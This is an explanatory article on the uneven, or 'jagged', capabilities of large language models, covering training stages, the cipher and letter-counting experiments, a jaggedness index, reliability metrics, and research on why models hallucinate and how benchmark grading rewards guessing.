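# Jagged Capability Profiles of Large Language Models and How to Build Reliable Products on Them

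## What a jagged capability profile is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People now use such models to write software, answer customers and prove theorems. Their abilities form a jagged capability profile, meaning a pattern of strengths and weaknesses so different from the human one that how hard people find a task does not predict whether a model will succeed at it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, which came out of work with Anthropic's model Claude. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites that proof in its introduction and a few lines later shows a picture of coffee mugs. Four of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them, but current models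 from several companies get the count wrong.

A person who can write a proof would miscount mugs only through carelessness, and a product team that sees a model do something difficult will tend to assume that it can safely do easier work of the same sort. That assumption mostly holds for a new employee, but it can fail badly for a model because its errors are what *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls "local" and "opaque". A model may answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Changing the phrasing, length or formatting of a prompt can change whether the answer is correct, so users can infer little from average accuracy about any particular answer.

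### How a model is made

Training starts with a very large body of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. The model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

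*Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, uses the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" as an example. Words like "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability, and "grapes" a very low one. Suppose the original text continued with "deserved" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.2. A separate program, the optimizer, calculates which weights to change, and by how much, so that "deserved" would get a slightly higher probability next time. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.69 at 0.5. Lowering this error over web pages, books and video transcripts is called next-token prediction, and it produces a base model.

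A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may produce another question, because lists of questions are common in real documents. Turning it into a usable assistant takes more training. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes the stages in the order the large developers carry them out. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on examples of instructions and good replies. The next is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which workers choose the best of several responses to a prompt and training adjusts the weights to make responses like the preferred ones more likely.

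In 2025 developers added a training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which soon took up much of their computing budget. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Raschka explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can label an answer right or wrong. Mathematics and code are the typical cases because such procedures are easy to write for them. Karpathy describes the two older stages as thin and short, whereas an objective reward lets developers keep optimizing for much longer. Over a long training run, models begin to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back over failed steps. A model trained to write out such steps before it answers is called a reasoning model. Karpathy counts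 OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, as the first product of RLVR.

Karpathy attributes this unevenness to what models are trained to do. Evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe, he writes, while training shapes language models to imitate text, collect rewards in puzzles and win the approval of people who rate chatbots. Their abilities therefore "spike" near subjects where a program can check the answers. This account is plausible, but he offered it after the unevenness had been observed, and it would take controlled experiments to show that a given weakness comes from a given stage of training.

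### Where the words come from

Researchers noticed before language models existed that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers had reached adult level at checkers and intelligence tests with comparative ease, while a one-year-old's perception and movement remained difficult or impossible to reproduce. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates what became known as Moravec's paradox with two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but matched people at the cat task only in the 2010s.

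Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined seeing and moving for something like a billion years, so people do them very well without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100 thousand years old. It feels hard because humans are not yet very good at it, and it might be easy for a machine.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked for evidence of Moravec's paradox and found that nobody had tested it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he imagines plotting all tasks by how hard they are for people and how hard they are for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs. Researchers find both groups uninteresting and leave them out of the discussion. The remaining tasks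 are those on which people and machines differ, so human and machine difficulty will be negatively correlated among them, whether or not that is true of tasks in general. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem for machines until around 2012, when performance at recognizing objects jumped with methods whose main ideas dated from the 1980s.

I̶n̶ effect the objection disposes of the paradox as a law of nature.

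Narayanan's objection about selection is much less damaging to the weaker claim behind jaggedness, that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Even data that seem to support the stronger claim need careful reading. Kelly and colleagues found that models were weakest in some of the categories people found easiest, but their pool contained only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, which is the kind of selection Narayanan criticizes.

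A decade later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described human competence as a landscape, an image many people still borrow. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power is water that slowly floods the land. The water is level because Moravec thought the potential of computers extended evenly over all tasks, but the capabilities of language models have been uneven.

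The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues about an experiment with management consultants. The paper proposed that some tasks are well within AI's capabilities while others, "seemingly similar in difficulty level", are outside them. Toner explains the accompanying diagram in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. A smooth line connects tasks that look about equally hard to a person, and a second line, which marks the limit of what the AI can do, weaves in and out across it. The abstract of the journal version, published in March 2026, describes the idea slightly differently, as AI assistance that improves people's performance on some tasks and worsens it on others. That is a claim about people working with a model, whose results can differ from those of the model alone.

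Karpathy introduced the term "jagged intelligence" in a social media post on 25 July 2024, using the example of a model that could not identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. O'Toole (2026) recounts in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the consultants paper, which he co-wrote. Karpathy answered that the word "jagged" might have come from there, and O'Toole thinks it probably did.

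### Uneven compared with whom

People are uneven too. A good tax lawyer may be hopeless at drawing, and Karpathy prefers a version of the popular diagram in which the human outline is as jagged as the machine's. The difficulty with models is that their profile has an unfamiliar shape. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that people's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, which is why exams and job interviews are informative. An employer who makes the same inference about a model is applying a rule learned from people.

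*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) builds this comparison into its definition. It defines a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people, and as jagged only to the extent that they differ. For example, the human average in the paper's data is 6.24 out of 15 problems, or about 42%, on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few small grids. A model with exactly those two scores would be perfectly smooth under this definition, even though its raw percentages are uneven.

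Morris and colleagues suggest comparing models with either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and this choice can change a model's profile considerably. They also compare models with people who have no tools. A calculator or a search engine would change the scores of both the people and the model. Finished products usually include such tools, so a product's profile may differ from that of the model inside it.

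A capability profile is an alternative to placing a model on a single scale of ability. No single level describes the leading models of 2024, which answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. Toner contrasts these results with a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that places GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary schooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high schooler, with the line continuing upward to an automated AI researcher.

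### A number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues also propose an index that reduces a profile to one number. The first step puts every task on a common human scale. For task i, take the model's score x, subtract the human mean μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score. Then clip it at a limit C, for instance 3:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

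Clipping keeps one absurdly superhuman skill from swamping everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J ranges from 0 to C. It measures the spread of a model's performance relative to people, not the level, so a model that is equally far above people on every task has a J of 0, as does a model that is equally far below them.

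Their worked example compares two Google models from 2025.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro: score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: z | Gemini 3 Pro: score | Gemini 3 Pro: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (problems solved) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Mean z | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

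For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the visual-puzzle z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, which is 3.01 / 2, or about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little in mathematics and much more on the puzzles, which narrowed the distance and lowered J by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues interpret the lower J as a smoother profile, but they call the scenario simplified and decline to endorse these particular benchmarks.

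Two tasks cannot establish a trend. If the puzzles were replaced with another task on which both models score −1.02, J would rise from 1.50 to about 1.65, and the same two models would appear to be growing more jagged. The tests also cap the scores, at a z of 2.50 for AIME and 1.57 for ARC-AGI-1. The mathematics score had almost no room left to rise, while the visual score had plenty. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47, which reflects the tests and the people who took them. The baselines also differ, because the mathematics test compares models with experts and the visual test does not. Finally, developers train toward well-known benchmarks. Karpathy complains that laboratories build practice problems around them and "grow jaggies" to cover them. If so, a higher score on a benchmark where models used to be weak may reflect only a narrow new skill.

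Commentators disagree about whether the real profile is becoming smoother. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick discusses a drawing by Tomas Pueyo in which AI ability grows so fast that even its weak spots end up beyond the human range, and the unevenness stops mattering. Mollick doubts this, partly because models do not permanently learn from new tasks. Toner lists other reasons to expect continued unevenness: some work is hard to check, some depends on knowledge scattered among colleagues and clumsy office systems, some takes place among people trying to trick the model, and some is physical. The index could not settle the disagreement alone, because a model above the clipping limit on every task would have a J of 0 however much its abilities varied above that limit.

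For a product, the lowest relevant score often matters more than the spread of scores. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompting and support, reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews in two days. These reviews are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence, and the researchers estimated that the same work would take humans about twelve work-years. But the system could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so a human expert still had to handle those cases.

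### One attempt and many

A profile gives one score per task but doesn't show whether the model would get the same score if tested again. Software usually picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities the network assigns, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers. Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results across repeated runs and small changes in the input.

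Most published scores are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and it measures what a model can do. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are correct, and it measures what a model does consistently. Kelly and colleagues trace pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues and pass^k to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues.

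If attempts were independent, each with probability p of success, the formulas would be short:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ

If a model's chance of success on each attempt at a task is p = 0.96, its chance of at least one success in four attempts is above 99.999%. Its chance of four successes in a row is 0.96⁴, or 85%, and its chance of sixteen in a row is 52%. The same multiplication applies to an agent, a model that acts over many steps by calling tools such as search or email, if it must get sixteen different steps right and its mistakes are unrelated. A 96% success rate on each step, which would look excellent on a leaderboard, then gives the agent only about a 52% chance of getting every step right.

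A model that fails a question once is more likely than average to fail it again, so real attempts are not independent. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 96% over a hundred questions. One has a 96% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, so its pass^4 is 85%. The other always gets the same 96 questions right and the same four wrong, so its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 96%. When some questions are harder for a model than others, applying the formula for independent attempts to its average score underestimates pass^k and overestimates pass@k.

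Teams therefore have to measure consistency by running the same cases repeatedly. If a model answers a question n times and gets c answers right, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Five correct answers out of six give a pass@1 of 83% for that question but a pass^4 of only 5/15, or 33%. The gap can be much smaller when averaged over a whole test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@1 of 97.8% on the questions of Kelly and colleagues. If every run had failed independently at that rate, its pass^4 would have been about 91.5%, but the measured figure was 97.5%. Its pass@4 was 97.9%, so extra attempts corrected almost none of its failures. A team using that model on similar work would gain much more from finding out which questions it gets wrong than from asking again.

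## Ciphers, letter counts and next-token prediction

Karpathy explained the unevenness of language models after people had noticed it. A harder test of such an explanation is to predict from a model's training where it should fail, and only then check what it does. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time. Autoregression means producing text by next-token prediction.

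McCoy and colleagues borrowed the method from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. Knowing what problem an animal has to solve gives a fair idea of what it will be good at. A language model in training mostly has to predict internet text, so they expected GPT-4 to do better on tasks that appear often in such text, and also whenever the correct answer was itself a likely piece of text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed rule and one right answer, where likelihood should not matter.

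### A cipher decoded by hand

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding it means subtracting 13 from each letter's position in the alphabet (1 to 26) and adding 26 if the result is below 1.

| Coded letter | F | g | n | l | u | r | e | r |
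|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its number | 6 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 21 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| After subtracting 13 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 25 | 8 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| Decoded letter | S | t | a | y | h | e | r | e |

With a shift of 2, the same message reads "Uvca jgtg!", and anyone who can decode rot-13 can decode it by subtracting 2 instead of 13. But people on internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and they rarely use other shifts. McCoy and colleagues estimate that rot-13 is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2, and over 100 times as common as a shift of 12.

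GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer has the right number of words, its first four words have the right lengths, and "not" is in the right place. The rest has little to do with the message, though it is good English. A person who slipped while decoding would more likely produce a misspelled word.

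Arithmetic gave a similar result. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, but it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common online, while the second has no particular use. In Pig Latin, a children's game that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end, GPT-4 scored 42% on the most common version of the rules and 23% on a rare one.

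The researchers then used the same cipher, rot-13, for every message and changed only how likely the answer was. They took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" A program replaced some of the words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the middle words produced a third set that was hardly English. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was a very unlikely one. On the simpler task of reversing a list of words, it scored 97% and 53%.

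### Why a likely answer is easier

McCoy and colleagues derived this prediction from Bayes' rule, a formula for weighing evidence against prior expectations. Write x for the coded message and y for a possible answer. A text predictor looks for the y that is most probable given x, and Bayes' rule breaks that probability into two factors:

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y)

P(x | y) is the probability of the coded message if y is the answer. P(y) is the probability of y as a piece of text, regardless of the message. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, P(x | y) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so P(y) can't change the result. A neural network, however, rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero to anything.

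Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so that P(x | y) is 0.9 for the right answer and 0.01 for a particular wrong one. If the two sentences are equally common in English, the right one is favored by 90 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common, the products become 0.9 and 10, and the wrong one is favored by about 11 to 1. The model has learned the cipher equally well in both cases. GPT-4 made an error that looks very much like this when it decoded "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". Both wrong words have the correct length, and "Annabeth" is a much more familiar name than "Annathon".

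Task frequency affects the other factor. A model trained on many examples of rot-13 should match messages to answers more precisely, which leaves P(y) less influence on the output. Accuracy should therefore be lowest when a rare cipher is combined with an improbable answer. The probability of the input matters less, since the model does not have to produce the input. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, it scored 21% on likely inputs and 11% on unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to find likely continuations should behave roughly as if it multiplied the two factors, though they do not assume that GPT-4 actually does so.

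"Embers of Autoregression" claims only that some tasks and answers are harder for a language model than others, not that a model cannot do them. Its experiments used plain requests with no instruction to work step by step, and the paper notes that the chat version of GPT-4 reversed word lists much better than the version tested. Because OpenAI does not publish its training data, the study estimated how common each task was from general internet text. The results fit the prediction well, but cause and effect are easier to establish when the experimenter controls every training example.

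### Small models with known training data

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small model from scratch only on solutions to the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers run in order. Bhatia invented a language for the puzzle with 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop. Each sentence describes the starting board in 16 tokens, then names the tile that moves at each step, and ends with the full stop once the puzzle is solved.

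To make the training data, Bhatia picked a million starting boards at random and had a conventional algorithm, the "teacher", solve each one. The model learned to predict the next token of these sentences. At first its moves were random and mostly impossible. After training, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 boards that were not in the training data, and it played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of them. It solved two more with different moves and failed on the last two. The puzzle has about 10.5 trillion possible arrangements, so the model could not have done this by memorizing a million of them.

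Bhatia then gave the model a board one move away from the solution. For example, if the board had tiles 1 to 14 in order, then the gap, then 15, the correct continuation in the invented language would be "15" and a full stop. The model made several moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. Given a solved board, where the only correct output is a full stop, it again moved tiles and ended with an impossible move. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%, so a check on its confidence would not have flagged them.

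The cause is how Bhatia chose the boards. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a sample of a million probably contains none. Every training solution does pass through a board one move from the end, so the model was trained on that final move a million times. But the move always followed a long list of earlier moves, and such a board was never written out as the opening 16 tokens. Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably fix this, but whoever assembles the data has to think of it first, and few people would expect a model that solves hard puzzles to need practice with easy ones.

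More data of the same kind does not always help either. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task that models failed even on new examples of the kind they had trained on. The task uses a hub with several separate paths leading out of it, each a chain of numbered points. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the hub and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path from the hub to the goal. Working backward from the goal makes this easy, because only one connection leads back from each point.

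The trouble comes from giving the model the correct earlier points during training. When it learns to predict the third point on a path, for example, it already has the first two, so it can look up which connection leads onward from the second without knowing anything about the goal. This shortcut works for every point except the first one after the hub, where the model has to choose a path. Once the model has the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later points. The first point alone is too little to learn the whole backward search from, because a search with even one wrong step gives an answer no better than a random one.

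The trained models behaved as predicted. They reproduced up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new ones they chose a path at random and followed it to the end, so with five paths they were right about one time in five. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put a random first point into the answer, the models nearly always continued along that path, whether or not it led to the goal. The researchers named the shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Even small models trained from scratch could learn the task when asked for the path in reverse order, starting from the goal. Training a model to predict all the points without showing it the earlier correct ones also worked, though only on some of the easier graphs. The failure thus came from the order and form of the training, since networks of the same design could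 represent the solution.

In both experiments, the failure was obvious once somebody tried the right input. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, describes a network whose failures barely showed in its average score. The network plays a "records game". In each round it reads a board of four records. Each record places a weight in one of five slots, but only the total in the first slot matters. A total of 12 or less makes the board Low, 24 or more makes it High, and anything in between makes it Neutral. A High board turns a hidden switch on, a Low board turns it off, and a Neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is Low with probability 1/2, Neutral with probability 1/4 and High with probability 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities of Low and High are swapped. The network has to predict these probabilities,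 so it must keep track of the switch through any number of Neutral boards.

Tsiokos trained the network three times. Over ordinary sequences of play, its average error was at most 0.0003 bits, well below the 0.01 Tsiokos had set as the pass mark. Tsiokos then constructed sequences in which a High or Low board was followed by up to eight Neutral ones. The error here was half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, and the pass mark was 0.02. The largest error was about 0.25 in all three runs. The correct predictions for "on" and "off" are exactly 0.25 apart, so at its worst the network did about as badly as if it had the switch in the wrong position. Eight Neutral boards in a row occur in about one in 65,000 sequences of that length, so they barely affect the average over ordinary play.

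Other errors occurred mostly near the boundaries between categories. In a later set of three runs, the network misread the category of 58, 328 and 87 boards out of 24,435, and nearly all of these had a first-slot total of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals and gave each possible value its own input unit, the network misread 0, 0 and 2 boards in three runs. With the same totals as fractions, it misread 317, 121 and 10. These networks have about 40,000 parameters and a different design from large language models, and Tsiokos leaves some of their failures unexplained. How often large models fail in this way is an open question, but the example shows that a network with a very low average error can still be completely wrong on inputs that somebody might one day supply.

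### What reasoning changed

If next-token prediction made these weaknesses unavoidable, training a model to reason before it answers should not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeating some of their previous experiments on the preview version of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024.

The gains were large, especially on rare versions of common tasks. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters. o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. Scores so close to the maximum can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in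 reverse. In the cipher task, o1 was about equally accurate with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a likely sentence, but it was more accurate with 13, the more common shift, when the answer was unlikely.

The likelihood of the answer still had a strong effect of its own. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's 51% and 13%, but the gap is no smaller. o1 also wrote more reasoning tokens for unlikely answers. Its accuracy was practically equal on the two kinds of acronym, but it used far more tokens on second letters, which suggests that the rarer version was still harder for it.

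McCoy and colleagues suggest two places where the bias might enter. Each step of the reasoning is also predicted text, so likely words may displace correct ones there too. A model that weighs several lines of reasoning may also favor the one that leads to a more plausible-looking answer. They propose giving such work to a component that doesn't use probabilities, such as a short Python program, whose output doesn't depend on how likely the decoded sentence is.

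Letter counting is the best-known weakness of this kind, and it has changed more. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. People usually attribute this to tokenization. A model may receive the word as D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters do not appear separately in its input.

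That is only part of the explanation, because models can spell their tokens. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.8% and 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. But to answer a counting question immediately, a model has to combine the spellings of several tokens and count the letters before writing anything. If it first writes the word out letter by letter, the letters become part of the text it is continuing, and it can process them one at a time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, did this and reliably found the single D.

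By September 2026 the problem had almost disappeared in models that could reason first. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran a letter-counting test before studying shopping agents. They asked six models five questions, 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times with it set high. Two questions were about "raspberry", including one about a letter it does not contain. The others used made-up words such as "waspbewwy", which a model could not have memorized. Overall accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with it.

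| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Spelled the word out with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives the share of answers in which the model wrote out or numbered the letters. Both Claude models usually did this in their visible replies even with reasoning off, and they made no errors. The OpenAI models almost never did, and reasoning made them much more accurate. The comparison covers only six models, and writing out the letters is evidently not always necessary, since GPT-5.4 hardly ever did it and was still right about three times in four. But its accuracy varied widely between words. Without reasoning,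 it correctly counted the single "s" in "laspbelly" in 99 of 100 attempts, but never the three "w"s in "waspbewwy". With reasoning, it got both right every time.

Changing only the reasoning setting raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 100, which rules out the strong claim that a model built on tokens can't count letters. In the path-finding task, the first point is hard to learn because the model has to produce it before writing any of the backward search. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that other researchers have proved some multi-step tasks learnable when the training text includes the intermediate steps. So what a next-token predictor can do depends a good deal on what it gets to write before the answer.

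The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that next-token training biases models toward familiar text and that this bias grows as the model becomes less sure of the answer. o1 still showed the bias clearly. The preview version of o1 is now two years old, so its 47% result is weak evidence of how well the newest models decode ciphers. For a product team, the practical question is whether the model actually does the reasoning. A team that switches reasoning off to save time or money may bring back an error it had stopped testing for, and Halimeh and colleagues found that the "off" setting meant rather different things for different companies' models.

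### Facts that cannot be worked out

Reasoning doesn't help a model work out a stranger's birthday, because it has nothing to reason from. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave "03-07" (7 March or 3 July), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Plausible but false statements that a model makes confidently are called hallucinations.

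Models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed, because spelling and brackets follow patterns that models learn better with more training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares this to sorting pet photographs. With enough labeled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph, however many examples it sees.

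One can even estimate how often a base model will get such facts wrong. Suppose its training text mentions birthdays 100 times, and 20 of these mentions concern people whose birthday comes up only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. The next birthday somebody asks about therefore has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a person the training text never covered. The model has no information about that person, but it has learned that sentences about birthdays continue with a date, so it supplies one. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365. The facts seen once are used here to estimate how many facts are missing, and the model may well remember the facts it saw once correctly.

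Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of this result, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, where one answer is right and nothing hints at which, the error rate satisfies the following inequality with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

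Here s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples N, and m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is, or how far its probabilities are from actual frequencies. Next-token training tends to keep δ small, because the optimizer will normally scale some of the probabilities up or down if that reduces the training error. With s = 0.2, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.005, or about 19%. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed error rate falls to about 8%. The familiar summary, that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% errors, is therefore close to accurate only for very large training sets.

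The assumption that nothing hints at the answer also matters. *Innovation*, a 2026 follow-up, restates Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem that a calibrated model's error rate is roughly the probability of meeting a fact absent from training, provided that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Many real facts are less arbitrary. For example, a surname gives some indication of where a person comes from, so a model can guess better than chance.

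The bound for birthdays is a special case of a general link between a model's errors in writing statements and its errors in judging them. Kalai and colleagues consider using a language model to sort a collection of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen errors. A statement is classed as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when sorting, apart from small corrections. If it misjudges 10% of the collection, about 20% or more of what it writes will be wrong. The same reasoning covers letter counting, where the facts, unlike birthdays, follow a rule, but the model is badly suited to applying it.

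All of this concerns base models, and later training could in principle teach a model to withhold an answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training has not done so thoroughly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns none, so a developer who trains for the highest score will end up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

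They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should then answer, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would lose it one point on average. The version that Nature published in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both parts of the argument and takes its title from the one about grading.

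OpenAI's companion article compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. The two models differ in many ways besides how OpenAI rewarded guessing, so the comparison illustrates the grading problem but doesn't prove that grading caused the difference.

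Wrong answers of this sort are therefore avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most of what people ask. A language model that abstains is a compromise between avoiding errors and being useful, and it depends on the model judging its own knowledge correctly. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions and still got 54% of the rest wrong.

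## Mathematics, code and reinforcement learning

Karpathy attributes models' strength in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the stage of training in which a program checks the model's answers. The algorithm is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Four attempts at one problem

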